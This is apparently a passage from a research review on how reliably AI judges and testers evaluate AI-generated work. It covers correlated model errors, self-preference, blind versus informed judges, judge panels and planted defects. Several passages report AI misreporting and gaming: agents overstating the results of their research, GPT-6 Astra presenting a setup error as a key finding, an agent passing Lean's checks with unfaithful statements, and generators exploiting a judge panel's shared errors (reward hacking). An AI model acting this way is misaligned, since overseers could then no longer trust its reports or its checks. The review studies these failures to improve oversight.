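A larger study also found shared failures when the instructions were clear. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems, chosen partly because their specifications were precise. The chance of passing every test for a problem rose from 88% for a single program to 91% for a vote among five programs from a mix of models. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Asking the models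 for unconventional solutions made little difference.

### Do different models give the same wrong answers?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested many more models on multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they looked at the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
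|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. These figures account for the models' accuracy and, on HuggingFace, other features of the models. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models, even if they came from different developers. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer.

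These rates don't show why the models agree. The models may have learned the same misconception, one of the wrong options may be especially plausible, or the official answer may be wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, which marked an answer correct if it matched their own. Such a judge misses an error only if it makes the same error itself, so

miss rate = P(judge wrong | generator wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong).

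Suppose the judge also gets half of the questions wrong that the generator got wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge fails to catch 30% of the generator's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, with three wrong options per question, it would fail to catch 17%. In the study, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own family. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

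Accurate models agree with each other more often, but that doesn't necessarily make them worse judges. A better judge might be wrong on 30% of the questions the generator gets wrong. Even if it gave the same wrong answer as the generator on 70% of those, it would miss only 21% of the generator's errors.

It also isn't settled whether better models make more similar mistakes. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures tended to overlap less with those of other models. The two studies used different models, and Kim and colleagues counted only identical wrong answers. Nogueira and colleagues compared test failures, and two programs can fail the same test in different ways.

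### Writing tests after seeing the code

A model that has just written a program can also write tests for it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) examined whether seeing the program makes those tests worse.

They had five language models write ten solutions to each of many Python problems. They kept only the faulty solutions, discarded any that failed more than half of the existing tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each problem. The models wrote new tests in two main ways. In one, a model continued the conversation in which the faulty program had appeared. In the other, it started a new conversation with only the task description. A test counted as detecting a fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it.

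Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models did better without the code.

When asked to reason step by step with access to the code, the models still detected about 13 percentage points fewer faults than when they worked from the description. One method had Claude Haiku 4.5 question and revise its first set of tests. This nearly doubled the number of tests, but the revised set still found fewer faults than the tests written from the description.

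The tests ran nearly all the lines of code in most conditions, so Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the results the tests expected. A test for the key-and-door level might walk the player into the door without the key. If the code wrongly lets the player through, a model that has read the code may conclude that this is intended and write a test that expects it, so the test passes and misses the bug.

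*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap of this kind in more than 6,000 difficult faults. For about a third of the faults, the generated tests made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. But the tests reported only 1% to 2% of the faults as errors, because their expected results were wrong. Having models write new expected results from the task description, without the code, helped only a little. In game-testing terms, the tests often reached the fault, but their test oracle accepted it.

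In the first study, tests written from the description alone did better but still missed three faults in four. The researchers selected difficult faults and used mostly small or inexpensive models, so this isn't a typical miss rate. But it shows that hiding the code solves only part of the problem. A model may misunderstand the task the same way twice, or the fault may be hard for any model to find.

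### When models check their own answers

To find out whether a model is especially likely to miss its own errors, researchers also need to test it on errors made by other models. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about medical images.

Six small models answered questions from five collections, and each then judged whether its own answers were right. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six models without being told who had written them. Some models accept more answers in general, and some produce more convincing errors. After the researchers adjusted for both differences, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher if the answer was its own.

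Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a model accepted 50% of other models' wrong answers, multiplying the odds by 2.32 would mean it accepted 70% of its own, and multiplying them by 8.53 would mean it accepted 90%.

Seeing its earlier answer doesn't fully explain this. When a model solved a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79% of cases. Using the model's verdicts as feedback didn't help much. After five rounds of checking and revision, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the collection, were still wrong and had the checker's approval.

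A model's ability to correct an error also gives some indication of whether it will notice that error in someone else's work. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in code. A small model revised each answer twice, once with feedback about the error and once without. The researchers kept the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, and asked a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which revision was better.

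Gemini chose the corrected version 87.7% of the time for errors it could also fix without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback, so it failed more than twice as often on the second group. This fits the idea that a model has trouble judging what it can't do, but some errors may be harder both to fix and to notice. The errors were planted, so the result doesn't show how often Gemini would miss its own errors.

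Since a model can repeat its own mistake, its agreement with itself is weak evidence that it is right. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured this agreement in ten models across 491 concepts. They asked each model to produce something with a particular property and then to check whether the result had it. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, and then answer the new question.

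Some models were much more consistent than others, but on medical questions, the more consistent models also tended to reproduce more of the mistakes that doctors had identified in earlier AI answers. This shows that consistency can't stand in for accuracy, though ten models are too few to establish that consistency causes mistakes. A model that always treats keys as reusable would be consistent in building levels that follow this rule and then approving them.

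### What researchers have measured in games

All the measurements of shared mistakes described here come from programming, multiple-choice questions, medical images and written answers. None of the game studies covered so far measures how much more often a tester misses defects in its own model's work than in other models' work. In their survey of AI for games, Luo and colleagues warn that a generator and its evaluator can share errors, but they cite research on language models in general.

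Some game studies come close to testing whether a generator and its tester make the same mistakes. Play2Code produced worse games when the generator reread its own code instead of using a tester, but the tester also got to play the game, which could explain the difference. Wu and colleagues looked for self-preference in models' scores for game projects, but a judge without self-preference could still miss the same bugs as the generator.

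In *GameGen-Verifier*, Jia, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared automated verdicts with human ones on 100 generated games. Their system derives specific requirements from a game's description, puts the running game into a state where it can test each one, and checks the result after a short interaction. For the key-and-door level, it could place the player next to the door without the key and try to walk through. Its verdicts matched people's up to 92.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for an agent that had to reach each situation by playing. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 generated all the games, so the results can't show whether the system was more likely to miss this generator's mistakes than another's.

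Tests with planted bugs also don't show whether a generator and its tester make the same mistakes. Luo and colleagues describe GBQA, a benchmark with 124 planted bugs in 30 games. It can measure how well a tester finds those bugs, but a language model writing its own games may introduce different bugs.

A direct test could follow the design Jin and colleagues used for medical images. Several models would each build games from the same prompts, and people or programs would run the games to establish which were defective. Every model would then test all the games without being told which model had made them. Researchers could compare how often each model missed defects in its own games and in the other models' games, and could repeat the test with and without access to the generator's code and guide.

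Such a study would need only about 320 defects, half from the tester's own model and half from other models, to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 45% and 30%. This assumes the defects are independent, and the study would need more if many were copies of the same mistake.

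## What changes when the output has no rules to run?

A program can start a generated game, try to open a locked door without the key and record what happens. It can't run an essay, a story or the prose of a research report in this way, so the judge has only the text, the prompt and its knowledge of the world.

Some qualities of a text are still open to checking:

| Output | What someone can run, look up or recompute | What rests on judgement |
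|---|---|---|
| Game | Whether a player can finish it, whether the door needs the key | Whether it is fun |
| Essay | Quotations, dates, sources, arithmetic | Whether the argument is persuasive and fair |
| Story | Length, whether names, ages and places stay consistent | Whether the characters convince and the ending satisfies |
| Research report | Code, statistics, citations, sometimes the whole experiment | Whether the question mattered and the interpretation is sound |

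Most checks on a text can expose faults but can't show that the text is good. For example, an invented quotation counts against an essay, but an essay can quote its sources accurately and still be bad.

### What a program can still check

Suppose an essay argues that a city should close its centre to cars, and says that shop sales rose by 12% in another city that did so. A program could find the source and confirm the figure. But if sales fell in five other cities that closed their centres and the essay leaves them out, the argument can be misleading even though every sentence is true. A judge will catch the omission only if it already has information about those cities or searches for other cases.

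Persuasiveness can't be looked up, so researchers compare an AI judge's grades with those of experts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, from the research organisation RAND, describes a test of five language models and five grading methods on four collections of expert-graded work, including persuasive essays. The models scored each piece on its own instead of choosing the better of two. Using a single rubric gave the best results, ahead of more elaborate methods such as splitting the task into separate criteria. Separate criteria suit a game, where a tester can check whether a door opens, but they may suit an essay less well because the value of one paragraph depends on the argument around it.

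In a story, the judge can at least compare one passage with another. In *CSWBench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write Chinese stories in which the characters sometimes switch to English. Under one criterion, called licensing, a switch passes if the character could plausibly make it, given what the prompt and the story establish about the character's languages and world. The researchers took 36 switches that had failed and added to each prompt one fact that would justify the switch. All 36 then passed, although the stories hadn't changed, so the verdicts did depend on the relevant facts.

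However, licensing barely distinguished the models. In the short stories, their average licensing scores differed by at most 0.06 points out of 5, while their scores for the quality of the whole text differed by up to 1.19. Nearly all the difference in quality between the models' stories was therefore a matter of judgement.

A research report is closest to a game, because it often describes something that other people can run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a new way of training models. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent method that people had invented and the agents had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's improvement. Owen and Bye subtitled their summary "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A judge that read only an agent's account of its work could not have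 checked the agent's claims against this measurement.

Running code isn't always enough to judge it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares manual review with automatic tests written by the original programmers as ways to score an AI agent's work on 18 tasks from open-source software projects. METR, which evaluates AI models, was concerned that agents might be much better at work that a program can score. If so, test results would overestimate how useful agents are for other work.

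### How to measure self-preference

When a verdict depends on judgement, it matters more who the judge is. The best-known worry is self-preference, where a model favours its own output. An early study, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), had language models score summaries of articles from one to five. The researchers converted each pair of scores into shares, so if GPT-4 gave its own summary 3 and Claude 2's summary 2, the shares were 60% and 40%. They also found that GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries.

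A share of 60% doesn't prove bias, because GPT-4's summary may have been better. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of quality, usually human scores. The calculation is then

self-preference = (judge − human, averaged over the judge's own work) − (judge − human, averaged over other models' work).

Suppose a judge gives its own essays an average of 8.0 and other models' essays 6.5, a gap of 1.5 points. If people give the same essays 7.4 and 6.4, the judge has overrated its own by 0.6 and the others by 0.1. Its self-preference is the difference, 0.5 points, and the remaining point of the gap reflects real quality. The formula subtracts the overrating of other models' essays because some judges overrate all essays. A judge that adds two points to every essay is inaccurate but has no self-preference.

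If the questions have known answers, researchers can use those instead of human scores. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* because earlier studies had relied mainly on subjective tasks. Those studies often found that larger and more capable models favoured their own answers more, which could mean that they were more biased or that they wrote better answers.

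Even when the correct answers are known, a model may accept a wrong answer to a question it finds hard, no matter who wrote the answer. A fair test therefore also needs other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison with medical images.

### Two judges of bilingual stories

Jiang and colleagues applied the formula to creative writing. Their models wrote short stories of about 700 characters and long ones of about 4,000. Two of those models, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also judged all the stories without being told which model wrote each one. They gave each story a total score out of 20, which combined licensing, how well each switch to English suited its context, what the switch contributed, and the quality of the whole text. Three people rated 180 of the short stories and 144 of the long ones. The rank correlation between the judges'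 average scores and the human averages was 0.86 for the short stories and 0.80 for the long ones.

The next table shows how far each judge's scores were above or below the human ones.

| Stories | Judge | Its own | Other models' | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | GPT-5.6-Sol | +0.55 | +0.19 | +0.36 (0.10 to 0.60) |
| Short | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.35 | −0.24 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.25) |
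| Long | GPT-5.6-Sol | −1.24 | −1.34 | +0.10 (−1.37 to 1.48) |
| Long | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.63 | +1.10 | −0.46 (−1.33 to 0.52) |

Only the first row shows a clear preference. The results for long stories don't rule one out, because people rated only 12 long stories by each judge. Those results are consistent with GPT-5.6-Sol favouring its own long stories by more than a point, or penalising them by as much.

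The first row also understates the preference, because the "other models" include GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which are from the same family as the judge. When Jiang and colleagues separated out these models, GPT-5.6-Sol favoured its own stories by 0.45 points over those from other families, and stories from other models in its family by 0.52. These figures are too close to tell apart, so the judge seems to have favoured a family style more than its own work. Wu and colleagues, however, found no statistically clear family preference in their game projects.

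Half a point out of 20 could still change a close ranking, so Jiang and colleagues ranked the models again without GPT-5.6-Sol's scores for the three GPT models. The order of all twelve models stayed the same for both short and long stories.

That check can't remove a preference that both judges share, and the published figures suggest there may be one. On the short stories that people rated, GPT-5.6-Sol's scores averaged 0.47 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. If only GPT-5.6-Sol favoured the GPT models, the gap between the judges should be about 0.84 points on those models' stories and 0.35 on the rest. But the ranking could have stayed the same only if the gap on the three GPT models' stories averaged about 0.36 or less. This calculation mixes a sample of 180 stories with the full set of 4,884, so it is only a hint.

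Both judges may like the GPT models' style more than people do. Or both may exaggerate the difference between good and bad stories, which would look like favouritism here because the GPT models wrote the highest-scoring ones. Comparing stories that people had scored equally would help tell these explanations apart.

### Grading research work by hand

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do. In the October round that Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new studies. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

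*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to a person's work. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information. Meanwhile, GPT-6 Astra was winning 98% of its runs of *Slay the Spire* at the basic difficulty, and confirming those wins doesn't require a rubric.

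A report can meet 65% of the criteria and still not be good enough to accept. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

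*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. Graders marked the work by hand, and none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, which may be why the index doesn't show the 17-point gap.

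Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is more serious than a model giving itself a generous score. A model that revises its work until it likes the result will stop too early, and a better example may not help if the model doesn't recognise it as better.

The finding could mean that a model favours its own work, that it favours anything that reads like AI writing, or that it doesn't notice what made the human version better. To narrow these down, each model could compare the human work with another model's work of the same quality as its own. If it still chose the AI version just as often, a preference for its own work would not be the cause, and replacing the judge with a model from another company would do little good.

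### Is judging easier than making?

Some people are optimistic about AI judges because checking work often takes less skill than producing it. Finding a route through the key-and-door level requires a search, but checking a proposed route takes only 15 steps. Most people can tell that a meal is bad even if they couldn't cook a good one. If this holds in general, a judge can supervise a much more capable generator, and judges will keep up as generators improve.

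The bilingual stories offer some support. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came fourth as a writer at both story lengths, behind the three GPT models, yet as a judge it ranked the twelve models in almost the same order as GPT-5.6-Sol (rank correlation 0.99 at both lengths). It could apparently recognise stories that were better than its own. But each model's rank depends on about 400 stories, so mistakes about single stories largely cancel out. Editors and teachers have to judge individual stories, which is harder.

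Even in games, the optimistic argument holds only for certain claims. A designer could lay out a *Refraction* puzzle by hand, but proving that *every* solution used the intended idea required a second solver. Research reports are also full of claims that are harder to check than to write. "No earlier study has measured this effect" takes a few seconds to write, but a judge has to search the literature to confirm it. If a report has 40 citations and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking the citations alone takes nearly seven hours, much longer than a model needs to write the report.

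Epoch found that models chose their own work over better work they were shown, which is even harder for the optimists to explain. If models could reliably recognise better work, they could write 20 drafts and submit the best one. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

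A more cautious position is that judging is easier than making only where a flaw leaves a visible sign. This explains the games well, because if a key is locked behind its own door, the flaw shows as soon as somebody plays the level, and every observer sees the same thing.

It also fits one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. In each of 36 long stories, they swapped English phrases between distant parts of the text, so that characters switched language at the wrong moments. With eight pairs swapped, the judges' average score for the whole text fell from 3.7 to 2.9 out of 5. Swapping Chinese clauses in the same way reduced it to 3.1. The judges detected this damage because it left phrases where they didn't belong. A coherent but lifeless story has no misplaced phrases, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judges would mark it down.

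Signs can also mislead. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused one criterion with another, such as correctness with relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on how well an answer was written and accepted wrong but well-formed answers. This also affects measurements that compare an AI judge's scores with human scores. If the judge and the people are both misled by fluent writing, their scores will be close and the judge will look accurate.

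The cautious position also has to account for who is judging, because a sign that is plain to one judge may mean nothing to another. Anyone who has read about the other five cities will notice what the essay on closing the centre to cars leaves out, but careful reading alone won't reveal it. Epoch's staff could see that their designer's simple chart communicated better than the cluttered one, but the models tended to prefer their own work even with plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

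A judge may also have to suspect a problem before it looks for evidence of one. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that recomputed the statistics would have confirmed the 22%, but a judge that knew how such experiments go wrong might have investigated why the answers were missing, then raised the limit and rerun the experiment.

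Unlike a game, a story can't be run to check a judge's assessment. If a judge praises a lifeless ending, the only further evidence is other readers' opinions, which may differ.

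## What makes an AI evaluator's verdict more trustworthy?

Developers can rely less on an AI judge's opinion by using exact checkers for questions that have exact answers. For other questions, they can choose what the judge sees, add other judges and measure how often the judge is wrong.

### Leave exact questions to exact checkers

A search program can determine whether a player can open a door without its key, so an AI judge shouldn't have to. Even if a language model has to explore the game first, a program can run the later checks. The Riot Games agent that Maniar and Banatt describe completes the main quest of their test game, with combat skipped, at a median cost of $0.69. A coding agent then turns the recorded run into a fixed script and revises the script until it completes the same quest. The studio can rerun this script on every later version of the game without paying for a model.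 If the script fails, the quest may be broken, or a designer may have moved a key on purpose.

The strictest checkers are in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic, usually by a program such as Lean. Writing one used to be extremely slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

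Lean can check a proof of a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement is the one the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because a proof of the wrong statement would then pass.

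Mismatches between a paper's main theorem and its Lean code are common enough to matter. According to Xena, OpenAI published 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that "the code checks" could easily assume so.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the problem by having AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of their own agent's translations as well formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. People reviewed the 67 translations that Lean accepted and the judges did not, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. The agent had used Lean's error messages to revise its work, and nearly half of the additional translations that Lean accepted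 as a result failed the test for faithfulness. An exact checker can therefore mislead a generator too, if it checks only part of what the user asked for.

It helps to separate checking that a formal statement matches what was intended from checking that the work satisfies it. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to compare a paper's theorem with the Lean statement, and leaves checking the proof to Lean. The model may wrongly call a statement faithful, but it can't make an unproved statement pass as proved. A game developer could similarly write "each key opens one door" as a formal rule, have a person compare the rule with the prompt, and have a program check every level against it. Any misreading of the prompt would then be in a one-line rule that anyone can inspect.

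The statement can be longer. Axiom Math's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

### Show the judge what the work had to follow

A judge evaluates whatever a program can't check. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on what it sees. They gave the same models the same task with and without the material the work was supposed to follow, such as a source document. They call a judge with this material "informed" and one without it "blind".

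In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A blind judge read the reply three times and found nothing wrong. An informed judge noticed that one of the passages gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Using a more expensive AI judge didn't make up for leaving out the source document. Three judges, whose list prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, assessed 1,100 claims. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it.

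People had marked 562 errors in a set of 400 answers. The blind judge found 366 of them, and the informed judge found 514, including 173 that the blind judge had missed. The informed judge missed 25 that the blind judge had caught. These counts depend on a small model that decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. Under a stricter rule, based only on whether the judge had quoted the faulty text, the blind judge found 95% of the errors and the informed judge 92%. But blind judges quote a lot of text, and in a related test they flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors.

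On news summaries, the main problem was false alarms. The blind judge flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the incorrect sentences and 31% of the correct ones.

Extra material can also make a judge less accurate. Adding a correct, human-written summary to the article raised the share of correct sentences that the judge wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. The researchers think it treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. When the judge saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source text, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors, with slightly more false alarms.

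Kumar and colleagues then had models revise their work using the judges' reports and scored the revisions with programs and answer keys. The table shows the results after one round, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Feedback | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
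| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told to revise, with no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact list of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first column, the blind judge's reports led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. Models told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331, the judge had wrongly reported 185 as failures, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else. On a smaller set of responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68% over three rounds.

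This blind judge had an unusually hard job because it saw neither the user's request nor the detailed requirements. But when it saw only the request, its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. On the questions, the blind judge's reports hurt results about as much as telling the model to revise did, so the pressure to change something may explain that loss.

Feedback from an informed judge doesn't always help. Gemini's informed reports made the arithmetic slightly worse, whereas those from a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, improved all three kinds of work, by 7, 16 and 6 percentage points. Blind feedback from either judge lowered every score, although the loss on arithmetic was small enough to be chance. The researchers had written down 83 testable predictions, mostly from a theory of control systems. Only 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they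 had set, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

These results are consistent with the finding that models write better tests from the task description alone, because a source document or prompt sets out what the work should do, while the generator's code shows only how the generator interpreted it. A judge of the key-and-door game therefore needs the original prompt and good evidence from play, such as the screenshots that helped in the game projects by Wu and colleagues. It should decide what the game ought to do before it reads the generator's guide.

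### Count how many independent judges there really are

A developer can also average the scores of several judges, which works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of n judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The sum of the errors has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging divides this total by n², so

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

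For m fully independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine judges count as nine independent judges if the correlation r is 0, and as one if r is 1. They count as two when 1 + 8r equals 4.5, which makes r about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

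Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between AI judges' errors, using nine models from seven developers. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When the models chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine were equivalent to two independent judges.

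The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 pairs, and wrong on 29 of those (9%).

On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Panels are still useful, because a developer needs correct answers to find out which judge is best, and a panel gives some protection against picking a poor one.

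Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The correlation was only about 0.05 higher between models from the same developer, and the two most similar judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Their shared errors remained across different model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

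Some of Kohli's sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge can be counted as wrong for siding with a minority of the people. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. The tasks also had only two or three possible answers, and judges of whole games or essays may be more or less alike than these were.

### What a panel can't detect

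Shared errors do more damage when a generator searches for work that the panel likes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this by splitting each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent, then for J judges

variance of the panel's error = var(c) + var(u) / J.

Adding judges reduces the effect of their individual errors on the combined verdict, but not the effect of errors they all share. Disagreement between the judges depends only on their individual errors, so it gives no information about the shared ones.

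Suppose five judges give a level 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The level's true quality might be 8, making them right on average, or it might be 5, meaning they all overrated it, by three points on average. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Detecting the shared error takes evidence from outside the panel, such as a playthrough or a person's opinion.

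They also derive a limit on how far a panel can be fooled by a search. If the panel's error has a variance of v and no heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the judges aren't biased overall, the best-scoring of K candidates is overrated on average by at most

√(2v × ln K).

For 100 candidates and judges whose errors have a variance of 1, the limit is 3.0 points for a single judge. Nine independent judges would reduce it to 1.0, but nine judges equivalent to two independent ones reduce it only to 2.1.

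In one experiment, Afrin and Shihab used a panel of five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The candidates included a correct answer for about 37% of the problems, but the panel picked one for only 10%. That was about 3 percentage points better than the judges did individually, and the panel overrated its choices less than they did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. The answers came from a very small model that was usually wrong, so these percentages are not typical.

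### Plant some defects

The most direct way to find out what a tester misses is to give it work with known defects. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) did this with the benchmark of 30 games described earlier. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, found 60 of the 124 bugs, or 48%.

That figure may overstate the models' performance. The list of bugs began as reports from an AI tester, and three engineers then removed the false ones. Any bug that tester missed isn't on the list, so other testers lose no points for missing it too.

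Planted bugs can also show why a tester fails. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), every method that reached a planted crash detected it, but an older system, Wuji, reached only about 30% of the crash points in one game. Better exploration would help it find more crashes. Faults in the game's logic were the hardest to find, and a tester can reach one without recognising it.

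A tester that reports a fault everywhere would find every planted defect, so researchers add harmless changes as a control. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) starts from runs in which AI agents handled clinical tasks correctly. The researchers made copies with an error planted in one step, such as a dose ten times too high, and 60 copies with changes that don't matter, such as an extra zero at the end of a decimal. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) describes a similar test that compares copies of working contest programs with one planted defect to copies with changes that have no effect. One kind of defect leaves a variable unable to hold very large numbers, so the program works until a value gets too big.

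Once a developer has written code to plant defects, repeating the test takes little work. But the generator may make kinds of defect that nobody planted. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) found that a judge can do well on planted defects but poorly when its verdicts are compared with people's, or the reverse, and recommends using both tests.

### Check a random sample, including work that passed

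Suppose a tester passes 800 of 1,000 generated levels. People check a random sample of 100 passed levels and find five defective. This suggests that about 5% of the passed levels, or 40, are defective. The 95% confidence interval is 2.2% to 11.2%, or 17 to 89 levels.

People also check 50 of the 200 rejected levels and find that 45 are defective, which suggests that about 180 of the 200 are. That makes about 220 defective levels in total, of which the tester missed 40, or 18%. Checking only the rejected levels would have revealed the false alarms but not the misses. At ten minutes a level, the 150 checks take 25 hours. Even if people had found no defects in the 100 passed levels they checked, up to about 3% of all passed levels could still be defective.

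The developer might hope to reuse these rates on the next batch. If s is the share of sound levels that the tester passes, a the share of defective levels it passes, and q the share of all levels it passes, then the share of sound levels is

θ = (q − a) / (s − a).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives this correction, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly estimates the judge's error rates from a sample that people have also labelled. In the example, s is 97% and a is 18%. If the tester passes 90% of the next batch, θ is (0.90 − 0.18)/(0.97 − 0.18), or about 91%.

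This works only if the tester's error rates stay the same. A better generator might no longer make the defects that the tester catches easily. If the tester misses 60% of the remaining defects, the same 90% pass rate would mean only 81% of the levels are sound. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can't generally be carried over from one agent to another, and recommends auditing a new random sample.

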